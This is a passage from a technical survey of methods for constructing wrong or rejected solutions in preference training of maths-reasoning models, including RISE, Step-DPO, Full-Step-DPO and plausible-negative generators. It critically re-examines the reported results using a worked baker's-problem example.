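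Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, aimed for more lifelike errors. They found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes were slips inside a sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. Their method, RISE, has the model plant slips like these in its own work:

1. Sample five solutions to a problem and keep one correct and one incorrect.
2. Go through the correct solution step by step, and prompt the same model to replace, swap or delete a few tokens in each step so that it contains an error. An edit changes about ten tokens.
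3. Discard any edited step that is too far from the original by edit distance.
4. Train on the ordinary pair of whole solutions together with one to three pairs of an original step and its edited copy.

Near-identical pairs invite likelihood displacement, so the loss includes a likelihood term that switches on only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edited\ steps}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{whole\ solutions}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_c<0]\,\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

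For an edited pair, $y_c$ is the correct step and $x$ includes the steps before it.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.9 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 gained about one point on each test and nothing on AIME 2024, where it solved 4 of 30 problems before and after. Xu, Yu and colleagues think the model's failures on AIME didn't come from small slips. That seems likely, and it limits the method's appeal for today's models, which make few such slips on easier problems.

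It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the planted errors, because RISE also trains on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. In the ablations on Qwen2-7B, no change lowered the MATH score by more than 1.8 points, out of a total gain of 7.7, so none of the ingredients varied explains most of the improvement by itself.

### Producing errors in bulk

Editing every solution with a strong model is expensive. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 3,000 flawed reasoning traces and then fine-tuned a small model to produce more like them. Their task was safety for models that read images. A correct trace goes through named checks, such as reading the text in a picture or predicting harm, before it answers. Gemini damaged each trace in one of five ways:

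- leaving out an essential check
- choosing a check that didn't fit the request
- running a check whose content didn't match its name
- inventing facts about the image
- making consecutive checks contradict each other

The fine-tuned perturbation model, with 3 billion parameters, then supplied the rejected responses for 18,654 pairs.

The perturbation model is given only the image and the question, so it writes a whole flawed trace from scratch instead of altering the chosen one. The developer has chosen the kinds of error but no longer knows where each one is, and the published procedure doesn't separately check that a sampled trace is worse. DPO on these pairs raised the share of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers that a judge gave top marks from 65.9% to 70.8% for safety and from 50.4% to 58.0% for helpfulness. But the experiments didn't include any other kind of rejected response,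 so they can't show that the gain came from using the perturbation model. The perturbation model is trained only to imitate the seed errors, whereas reverse reinforcement learning rewards a model for making convincing errors.

When a program can generate the answer, editing the program takes even less work. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, did this for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. (It is unrelated to the ARC science questions.) They made some rejected grids by changing one part of the program that encodes the rule and running it again. They made others by shifting the correct grid, thickening its shapes or adding random noise.

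DPO raised accuracy over SFT by an average of 2.5 points across three models and six benchmarks when the best construction was chosen for each model and benchmark. The four families of direct alterations averaged gains between 1.7 and 2.0 points. Random noise, the least carefully designed of the four, was only 0.4 points behind the best, so designing the error carefully added little, as with random digits.

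### Branching from a correct opening

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had the model write the error itself. They cut a correct solution after a random step and sampled new endings until one reached a wrong answer. They raised the temperature to make errors more common, but a high temperature throughout produced garbled text, so they started at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4.

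The method assumes that every step before the cut is correct. In a sample of 87 solutions with correct final answers, Lu, Zhou and colleagues found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. The assumption would hold less often for multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess can produce a correct final answer despite faulty steps.

The cut only sets the earliest point at which the error can occur. If the baker's solution branches after "6 × 12 = 72 rolls," the new ending might subtract correctly and then make a mistake in the division. DPO would then lower the probability of the correct subtraction wherever its wording differed from the chosen response.

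Lu, Zhou and colleagues apply the loss only to the text after the cut. This changes nothing for a single pair, because identical openings cancel in the DPO loss anyway. They report that adding branched pairs to ordinary ones gave better results than ordinary pairs alone on three 7-billion-parameter models. The improvement therefore comes from the data rather than the restricted loss. A 20-billion-parameter model reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH, which was strong for an open model in 2024.

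Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in the same year, is stricter. It finds the first wrong step in a failed solution and contrasts it with a correct step in the same place. Everything before that step becomes part of the prompt, and everything after it is dropped. Let $s_{<k}$ be the correct steps so far, $s_c$ the correct next step and $s_r$ the wrong one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Step}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

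This is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt and shorter responses. The table shows what each part of the baker's solution and its altered copy contributes to the gradient:

| Text in the chosen and rejected responses | DPO on whole solutions | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "6 × 12 = 72 rolls." in both | Cancels | Part of the prompt |
| "72 − 45 =" in both | Cancels | Cancels |
| "27" and "33" | 27 up, 33 down | 27 up, 33 down |
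| "left." in both | Unequal pushes up and down | Unequal pushes up and down |
| "27 ÷ 3 = 9 bags." and "33 ÷ 3 = 11 bags." | First up, second down | No gradient |

The main difference is in the last row. Dividing 33 by 3 does give 11, so DPO on whole solutions penalizes a correct division that used a wrong number from an earlier step. Step-DPO does not penalize it. If the rejected step is instead the model's own typical error, "72 ÷ 3 = 24 bags.", the correct and wrong steps differ in the operation. Both start with "72", which cancels, so training first pushes the model towards the minus sign and away from the division sign.

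Lai's group found that steps sampled from the model itself worked better than steps written by people or by GPT-4, because the outside steps were unlike what the model would write. This is a reason to prefer branching to editing by another model, though RISE avoids the problem by having the model edit its own work.

The 2024 scores don't show whether RISE or Step-DPO is better. With Qwen2-7B, RISE beat Step-DPO on MATH by 59.9% to 55.8%, but RISE appears to have started from Qwen's own instruction-tuned release and Step-DPO from a checkpoint that Lai's group had fine-tuned on maths. With Qwen2-72B, Step-DPO was ahead by 70.8% to 69.8%.

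The chosen and rejected responses can also diverge after a shared error. *Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. In one type of pair, the rejected response was a flawed line of reasoning, and the chosen response was the same reasoning followed by a correction. The flawed text appears in both responses and cancels, so DPO neither encourages nor discourages the original error. It trains the model to check its reasoning instead of answering straight away. Replacing these pairs with more of the other types lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 62.2% on one benchmark and from 66.0% to 64.4% on another, and left accuracy on a third almost unchanged.

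### Finding the step that decides the answer

Step-DPO requires finding the first wrong step. Lai's group used GPT-4 for this, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several alternatives, including searching over many continuations. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, takes its labels from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps.

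These replacements share an idea that Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, worked out in detail. Stop a solution after some step, let a model finish it many times, and count how often the answer comes out right. This fraction estimates the value $Q$ of the partial solution. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it causes:

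$$A(s_i)=Q(x,s_1,\dots,s_i)-Q(x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gets the baker's subtraction right two times in three, and otherwise writes 33. Invented values for the rest might look like this:

| Solution so far | Chance of a right answer | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. | 0.95 | +0.30 |
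| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 33 left. | 0.05 | −0.60 |

The advantages show, without anyone reading the steps, that the subtraction decides the answer. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitably sampled pairs of next steps has the same optimum as a form of RL that multiplies each step's log-probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 1.6 for the multiplication, 20 for the correct subtraction and 0.002 for the faulty one. The model therefore learns most from the subtraction, where it was most likely to go wrong.

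In their experiments, they estimated values from groups of five attempts, counting a group as a success if any attempt was right. This makes the estimates steadier for steps from which the model usually succeeds. It also shifts the signal towards errors. In the example, the chance of success is already 99.5% after the multiplication, so the correct subtraction can add almost nothing, while the faulty one cuts it to 23%.

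The procedure they ran was simpler than the theory. For each problem, they sampled eight failed solutions from the SFT model, found the first step from which attempts to continue tended to fail, and cut the solution off there. They used this truncated solution as the rejected response and a complete correct solution as the chosen one. The two needn't share the same opening steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these pairs.

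Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems with correct solutions, all generated by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then applied DPO. On both GSM8K and MATH, DPO with truncated failures matched SFT on about eight times as many synthetic problems. But SFT is a weak baseline, because fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions already helped as much as doubling the data. The failures therefore account for a factor of about four.

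Pairing right and wrong solutions at random gave no improvement over SFT on MATH, and the results got worse as the data grew. Tuning $\beta$ didn't fix this. Pairing solutions as different as possible by edit distance helped a little, but still did worse than truncation. Setlur and colleagues attribute these results to DPO on whole solutions rewarding useless steps and punishing sound ones. In line with this, random pairs failed to improve the model's chance of success at the early steps, where it mattered most, while truncated wrong solutions improved it at every step.

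Random pairing worked in a later experiment by Tu and colleagues, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by six points. The starting models and data differ too much between experiments to explain why it worked there, but the result shows that a model can learn from an error that nobody has located.

Step-level pairs can fail too, if the SFT model has overfitted. Setlur and colleagues showed this on a toy problem, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard decision is the first move out from the centre. Step-level DPO quickly learned to make that move when it started from an early SFT checkpoint, but it did not improve a checkpoint that had memorised the training graphs. Attempts that rely on the memorised shortcut succeed on the training problems, so the estimated advantage is high and DPO strengthens the shortcut.

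Later work supports the emphasis on decisive steps. *GPO* (2025), which builds its training around critical steps, reports scores 1 to 7 points higher than ordinary DPO's in all seven of its comparisons.

### Weighting every step

Keeping only the first wrong step throws away whatever the other steps could teach. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, keep them all and give each a weight. The gradient becomes

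$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\sum_i a_i^{c}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_i^{c}\mid x,s_{<i}^{c})-\sum_i a_i^{r}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_i^{r}\mid x,s_{<i}^{r})\right]$$

where a process reward model gives step $i$ a score $r_i$, and

$$a_i^{c}=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},\qquad a_i^{r}=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

High-scoring steps get the most weight in the chosen response, and low-scoring steps get the most weight in the rejected response. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the weights differ.

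With Full-Step-DPO's weights, the text shared by both responses no longer cancels. Suppose each step of the baker's correct solution scores 0.9, the steps of the altered copy score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\gamma=1$. The shared multiplication has a weight of 0.33 in the chosen response and 0.19 in the rejected one, so on balance the model learns to repeat it. This improves on DPO, which gives the multiplication no credit. But the second step has weights of 0.33 and 0.42, which apply to the whole step, so the model becomes less likely to write "72 − 45 =" even though those words are correct in both responses. Full-Step-DPO therefore suits separately written solutions better than near-copies.

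The scores are easy to obtain. Xu, Mao and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A single label is often misleading, since a correct multiplication gets a 0 whenever a later step fails. These errors average out across many solutions, so the reward model learns roughly how often a step leads to a right answer. The researchers report that their method beat both DPO and Step-DPO on four base models.

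### Written errors against sampled ones

Few studies directly compare deliberately written errors with a model's own failures. *Long Listening Thoughts* makes this comparison, but for audio rather than maths. Kim, Yang and colleagues gave an 80-billion-parameter language model each question, its correct reasoning and a text description of the recording, and had it write a plausible mishearing with the same length and format. They also put the questions to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they were going to train, and kept its wrong answers.

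Writing an error into a correct solution gave far better coverage than sampling for wrong solutions, because a strong model seldom fails. From 50,000 questions, writing errors yielded 31,400 wrong traces that later stages of the pipeline could extend into a verified correction. One round of sampling yielded 4,100. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions already covered.

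One might expect written errors to be much less likely under the model than sampled ones, and so to risk the squeezing effect. Before training they were. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per token, where a lower figure means more likely text:

| Trace | Base model | After SFT, at the start of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (chosen) | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| Written error (rejected) | 2.51 | 1.95 |
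| Sampled error (rejected) | 0.77 | 1.62 |

SFT on correct traces taught the model their style. The written errors imitate that style, so they became more likely, while the model's old mistakes became less likely. The gap between the two kinds of error shrank from 1.74 to 0.33.

After DPO, the model trained on written errors scored 78.2%, 63.7% and 66.0% on three benchmarks, while the model trained on sampled errors scored 77.9%, 63.7% and 65.8%. These are single runs, so the result is a tie. The comparison is also slightly unfair to sampling, because the sampled errors came from the base model and were out of date by the time DPO began. Fresh samples from the SFT model might have done better. Still, the result is a good reason to use written errors where failures are scarce.

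### Checking an edited solution

An edit can go wrong in several ways. Here are three bad edits of the baker's solution:

| Edited solution | Problem |
|---|---|
| 12 × 6 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. 27 ÷ 3 = 9 bags. | It is still correct |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 33 left. 27 ÷ 3 = 9 bags. | The last step ignores the error |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 33 (not 27) left. 33 ÷ 3 = 11 bags. | The edit is visible |

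A developer should first confirm that the edited solution is wrong. Swapping the two factors in a multiplication leaves a solution correct, although Xu, Yu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a mathematical solution. PORT's digit scheme ensures only that the new step differs from the old one. For a complete solution, an outcome checker can catch edits that leave the answer unchanged, such as those in the first two rows of the table, which both still end in 9. It can't check a single step, but a program can redo the arithmetic. For other kinds of errors, the developer can have the model finish the solution several times from the edited step and see whether its success rate drops. The survey of reward models describes a related method, CausalFlow, which tests whether a suspect step caused the failure by changing it.

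The later steps must also follow from the error. If the rejected response returns to 27 after writing 33, it shares the correct ending with the chosen one, which makes displacement more likely. The developer can avoid this by recomputing the later steps or by running an altered program, as DIARC's rule edits do. The developer can also have the model continue from the error. Sometimes the model will correct the mistake, and the developer should then discard the response or use it as a chosen one. Step-DPO avoids the issue by ending the rejected response at the faulty step.

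The third check is whether the rejected responses share a feature that reveals the edit. If they all contain the same odd phrase or kind of change, the model can widen the margin by avoiding that feature and learn little about the problem. Yang and colleagues suspect something like this happened in DIARC, where GPT-5.4's edits to the puzzle rules tended to fall into a few recurring types. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell for all three models when the number of edited tasks rose from 100 to 200, and recovered at 400, when the edits were more varied. The drops were between 0.5 and 1 point, measured on 400 puzzles, so they may be noise, but the concern is reasonable.

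Having people check a sample of the written errors helps. Kim, Yang and colleagues asked annotators to listen to the recordings and read the errors. The annotators judged 77% of the errors believable, and only 1% of the errors mentioned the text description that the writing model had used. Believability is a loose standard, though, since pairs of annotators agreed on it only 66% of the time, little better than chance given how often they said yes.

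A small classifier can provide an automatic test that takes little compute. It is trained to distinguish edited solutions from the model's own failures without seeing the problems. If it succeeds easily, its most useful features show what to fix. The reference model's log-probabilities provide another clue, since the model would hardly ever make an inserted error to which it assigns a very low probability.

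## Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write wrong solutions, rewarding it for reaching a wrong answer through reasoning that looks sound. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* and used the model's output as rejected responses in DPO. Their study is one of the few to compare three sources of rejected responses on the same models: sampled failures, a generator trained with a judge, and their own generator, whose output they call plausible negative samples. The plausible negatives gave the highest average score on all three models. But these scores were only about half a point higher than those of the same models without any DPO, a much smaller gain than the abstract reports.

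### Scoring how sound a solution looks

The method first needs a score for the quality of the reasoning. Di and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem in DAPO-Math, a public set of maths problems, and paired right solutions with wrong ones. They then trained a reward model, starting from Qwen3-4B, to score the right one higher. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big)+\lambda\big(r(y_c)+r(y_r)\big)^2$$

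The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a pair scored 5 and 3 has the same loss, 0.127, as a pair scored 1 and −1. The second part adds $64\lambda$ to the loss of the first pair and nothing to the second, so the scores settle symmetrically around zero. Without it, all the scores could drift up or down together, and the fixed cut-offs used in the next stage would mean little.

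The reward model ranked 98.9% of 14,181 pairs correctly. On pairs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to MATH problems, it ranked 81.4% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1 and 48.5% for Qwen3-4B before the training. It ranked nearly one in five of these MATH pairs wrongly, and the next stage trains another model to exploit such errors.

### The reversed reward

The generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and goes through 200 steps of GRPO, with eight solutions per problem. Its reward combines four scores:

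- The format score is 1 if the response passes five structural rules and a judge finds real working in it, and 0 otherwise. The rules require a marked block of reasoning, followed by a final answer in a box.
- The accuracy score is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
- The reward-model score, $m$, runs from 0 to 1.
- The reasoning score, $c$, also runs from 0 to 1. A judge gives up to three points each for relevant steps, a conclusion that follows from the steps, obedience to the instructions, and freedom from repetition or mixed languages. The total is then divided by 12.

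Without the format score, the generator could get its solutions marked wrong by leaving out the final answer. The points for a conclusion that follows from the steps discourage wrong solutions whose later steps ignore the error.

To get $m$, Di and colleagues limit the reward model's raw score to between −3.5 and 3.5 and round it to the nearest of eleven values: 0, ±1, ±2, ±2.5, ±3 and ±3.5. They then add 3.5 and divide by 7. A raw score of 3.0 becomes $6.5/7=0.93$. A raw score of 3.2 also becomes 0.93, so the generator gains nothing from a slightly higher score. The whole reward is

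$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,m+0.5\,c & \text{if the format is right and the answer is wrong}\\ 0.5\,c & \text{if the format and the answer are both right}\\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the generator writes this for the baker's problem: "A baker's dozen is 13, so 6 trays hold 6 × 13 = 78 rolls. 78 − 45 = 33 left. 33 ÷ 3 = 11 bags." The arithmetic is correct and each step follows from the one before, but the problem says that a tray holds 12. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

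| Response | Raw score | $m$ | $c$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's dozen, 11 bags | 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| The forgotten sale, 24 bags | −1.2 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| The correct solution, 9 bags | 3.2 | not used | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The garbled answer | not used | not used | not used | −1.00 |

Di and colleagues describe the reward for correct answers as neutral, but GRPO compares each solution's reward with its group's average. The average reward of these four is 0.74 and a correct solution earns at most 0.5, so training makes the correct solution less likely. This will usually happen when a group contains several wrong solutions, because a well-formatted wrong solution earns at least 1.

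### The comparison

Di and colleagues trained three target models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first with ordinary RL and then with DPO. The chosen responses were the target model's own correct solutions. The rejected responses came from rejection sampling, the judge-trained generator or the generator of plausible negatives. They built the generator of plausible negatives on Qwen2.5-7B and used the same one for all three targets.

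The judge baseline is hard to interpret because Di and colleagues describe it only as a model trained with quality evaluation by a language-model judge. Their appendix includes the judge prompts for their own reward but doesn't explain how they trained the baseline, so it isn't clear how much the two generators' rewards differ. The baseline also provides little evidence about judges that select from the target model's own failures.

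Another baseline used SFT on wrong solutions, without DPO. It followed *Learning from Mistakes* (Xueyun, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used this method to improve performance outside the training domain.

These are the averages over seven tests, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| RL | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
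| RL, then SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO, rejection-sampled negatives | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO, judge-trained generator | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then DPO, plausible negatives | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible negatives were the only addition to RL that didn't lower the average. SFT on wrong solutions did better on the two science tests, ARC and GPQA, than its overall averages suggest, even though the training covered only maths. On those tests, it beat RL by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 2.3 on Llama, but lost by 1.2 on Qwen2.5-7B.

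### The gain over reinforcement learning

The averages Di and colleagues print are lower than these because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's scores after RL add up to 315.45. Dividing by eight gives the printed 39.43, but dividing by seven gives the true average, 45.06. The mistake doesn't change the ranking, but it makes every difference between averages an eighth too small. In the corrected averages, plausible negatives improve on RL by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 for Llama.

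The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over RL-trained models, which doesn't follow from these results. The relative gains don't match it either, at 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%. The nearest figure comes from a separate experiment that applied DPO with plausible negatives to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the RL stage. That raised the average from 40.3 to 42.3, a gain of 2.0 points over the untrained model. The current version of the paper, its second, still has the 2.03% figure and the faulty averages.

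The changes on individual tests are uneven:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +0.4 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +3.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| OlympiadBench | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| AMC | −1.2 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| ARC | +4.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| GPQA | −3.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B's average gain depends on ARC. Over the other six tests, its average falls by 0.2 points, with losses on GPQA, AMC and OlympiadBench.

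AIME scores rose in all six cases, which is the most encouraging result, but the gains are small. Each AIME score covers ten attempts at 30 problems, so a gain of 0.7 points is two more correct attempts out of 300. The largest gain is only 11 attempts, which could come from two problems. Di and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary across training seeds, so we can't tell how much the averages would change if they trained again, and a half-point lead could easily disappear.

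### Compared with the model's own failures

Plausible negatives beat rejection-sampled ones by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 5.0 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.9 on Llama. On the five maths tests alone, the leads are 0.6, 3.3 and 1.1 points. The overall leads are larger than those over RL alone and are better evidence for the method, but bad training runs may explain part of them.

On Qwen2.5-3B, DPO with rejection-sampled negatives lowered the GPQA score from 32.3 to 21.2, which is no better than guessing among four options. Llama's score also fell to 21.2, from 30.8. Something seems to have gone wrong in those runs, perhaps with the format of the answers. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate at which Xu, Peng and colleagues saw DPO collapse on reasoning traces with a very small $\beta$. Di and colleagues don't report their $\beta$, the number of pairs, or any tuning of the settings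 for each kind of negative. With gentler training, rejection-sampled negatives might have done better.

The order of training also puts rejection sampling at a disadvantage. RL had already made the models' own failures less likely, so DPO on more of those failures taught them little that was new. The plausible negatives came from a different model and probably contained errors that the trained models hadn't made during RL. Any new source of mistakes might have helped, whether or not the mistakes were convincing. Di and colleagues could have tested this by training Llama against ordinary failures from Qwen2.5-7B, but they didn't.

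### Removing parts of the reward

In their ablations, Di and colleagues changed the generator's reward and used its output for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without the RL stage:

| Generator's reward | Five maths tests | ARC and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.3 | 57.9 |
| Full reward | 34.5 | 61.8 |
| No requirement for a wrong answer | 27.0 | 49.8 |
| No format score | 31.5 | 55.6 |
| No reward-model score | 32.3 | 59.4 |
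| Reward-model score without rounding | 32.3 | 59.4 |

Allowing correct answers did by far the most damage. When the generator's answers no longer have to be wrong, it still gets a higher reward for better reasoning, so it probably writes many good solutions, and DPO then trains the target model against them. Checking the generator's answers again before DPO would remove these solutions, but Di and colleagues don't describe doing this.

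The next most harmful change was removing the format score, which stops the generator from leaving out its answer. When the rejected responses are incomplete, DPO trains the model to distinguish complete responses from incomplete ones, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can already do.

Using the reward-model score appears to raise maths results by about two points, and rounding the score appears to help just as much. Di and colleagues argue that without rounding, the generator exploits tiny differences in the score late in training. This may be right, but each result comes from one generator and one DPO run, and results could also vary by a point or two between runs by chance. Di and colleagues also state that removing the reasoning score had a similar effect, but their results table doesn't include that run.

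Only the full reward raised the maths average above the untrained model's. The gain was 1.2 points, though the MATH score fell from 75.0 to 74.6. Over all seven tests, this DPO run gained 2.0 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary RL. The ablations don't include rejection-sampled negatives, so they can't show whether the untrained model would have learned as much from its own wrong solutions.

The method also takes more compute than rejection sampling, because a developer has to train a reward model, call a judge throughout an RL run and then sample from the finished generator. Di and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the RL alone.

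### How convincing the negatives are

Di and colleagues argue that rejection-sampled negatives are too easy to tell apart from correct solutions. They scored solutions with their reward model and measured the Wasserstein distance between groups, which is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match another's. Plausible negatives were 1.12 from correct solutions, and rejection-sampled negatives were 3.70 away. In one example, a plausible negative scored 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and a rejection-sampled negative −3.13.

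These measurements are close to circular. The same reward model helped train the generator, so training should produce high scores even if other readers would easily spot the errors. The low scores of ordinary failures are also unsurprising, since the reward model was trained on pairs in which sampled failures were the worse response. Scores from an unrelated judge or from mathematicians would be more useful.

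A solution that fools a reward model may be one the target model would hardly ever write. The generator was built from Qwen2.5-7B, so its text should be fairly natural for that model but less so for Llama. A wrong solution can also score highly without sharing much wording with the chosen response, so these negatives can be hard for the reward model to detect and still carry less risk of displacement than a solution with one altered number.

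Di and colleagues also compared the kinds of error by having another language model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, assign each wrong solution one type from a list by Xueyun and colleagues. Most rejection-sampled negatives had logical errors, such as a faulty inference or a false premise. Plausible negatives mostly had knowledge errors, such as a false fact, a misquoted theorem or a wrong definition. Di and colleagues think knowledge errors are better for training because the reasoning around them stays coherent.

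A less favorable explanation is that a small reward model may detect invalid steps more reliably than false theorems. RL would then train the generator to use false theorems because this particular reward model misses them. Much stronger judges have also given high marks to proofs that relied on invented facts. If the target model's own mistakes are mostly logical, as the sampled failures suggest, training against false theorems doesn't address its main problem. For example, a model that leaves out the sale in the baker's problem would learn little from a rejected solution about a baker's dozen.

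### Steering away from a careless copy

A flawed model can also be useful without writing any rejected responses. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, use one to score individual tokens in the solutions of the model they are training. Their method builds on on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and a teacher supplies a training signal for each token. In an existing variant, the teacher is the same model with the reference solution in its prompt. Pei and colleagues argue that this makes the student overconfident, because a teacher that already has the answer seldom hesitates or backtracks. They use a careless teacher instead and train the student to move away from it:

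1. The student writes a solution.
2. The student reads its solution and describes a bad habit that would spoil it, such as skipping a particular check.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the solution twice, once with that description in its prompt and once without.
4. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that the description made more likely.

Let $p_{\mathrm{neg}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the frozen copy's probabilities for a token with and without the description, and $p_\theta$ the student's. The loss for that token is

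$$\mathcal{L}_t=\frac{G_t}{2-p_\theta}+\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_\theta},\qquad G_t=\max(0,\ p_{\mathrm{neg}}-p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with $\alpha=0.01$. The gate $G_t$ leaves a token alone unless the description raised its probability. The last term keeps the student near the starting model. When Pei and colleagues removed it, training became unstable after about 120 steps.

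Suppose the student forgets the baker's sale and writes "72 ÷ 3 =". A description of someone who skims the question might raise the probability of the division sign from 40% to 70%, so its gate is 0.30. It might raise that of the equals sign from 99.0% to 99.2%, for a gate of 0.002. The gradient of the first term with respect to the token's logit is

$$G_t\,\frac{p_\theta(1-p_\theta)}{(2-p_\theta)^2}$$

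If the student's probabilities still match the frozen copy's, this comes to 0.028 for the division sign and about 0.00002 for the equals sign. The usual loss for discouraging a token, $-\log(1-p_\theta)$, would give $G_t\,p_\theta$ instead, which is largest for tokens to which the student assigns high probability. Most of those are punctuation and grammar, and training against them can ruin the student's writing.

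Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems without using the answers. Qwen3 can answer directly or write a long block of reasoning first, known as thinking mode. The gains below are averages over seven maths tests with thinking mode off:

| Model | Teacher with the solution | Careless teacher | 95% interval for the careless teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.1 | +2.3 | 0.7 to 4.0 |
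| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +7.5 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.3 | +6.0 | 4.0 to 7.9 |

These gains are much larger than those from plausible negatives, but the models had more room to improve. With thinking mode off, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 23.8% to 35.8%, while the untrained model scored 75.8% with thinking mode on. Words and phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", became about twice as common in its responses on AIME and HMMT, another competition. Much of the improvement may therefore come from habits of checking its work that the model already shows in thinking mode. With that mode on, the average gain was 3.0 points, and more than half of it came from a 12-point rise on OlympiadBench. Scores on the other six tests rose by 1.5 points on average.

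Pei and colleagues also replaced the careless teacher's description with a random Wikipedia passage, which worked about as well on Qwen3-4B. When the method used policy gradients, the passages did better than descriptions based on the student's latest solutions at all three model sizes. On Qwen3-8B, the gains on four tests were 5.8 points with passages and 2.8 with descriptions. This fits the earlier results with random digits and noisy grids, where crude flaws were nearly as useful as carefully designed ones, or more useful. It also counts against the idea that the bad example has to be convincing.

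### Letting a weaker model write the solutions

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, keep a strong teacher but have a weaker model write some or all of the solutions. In ordinary on-policy distillation, each token in the student's solution gets the reward

$$R_t=\log\pi^{*}(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and both see the same text up to that point. Training raises the token's probability if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. Hwang and colleagues leave this reward unchanged. If a weaker model $\pi_n$ writes the text, the expected reward for its next token is

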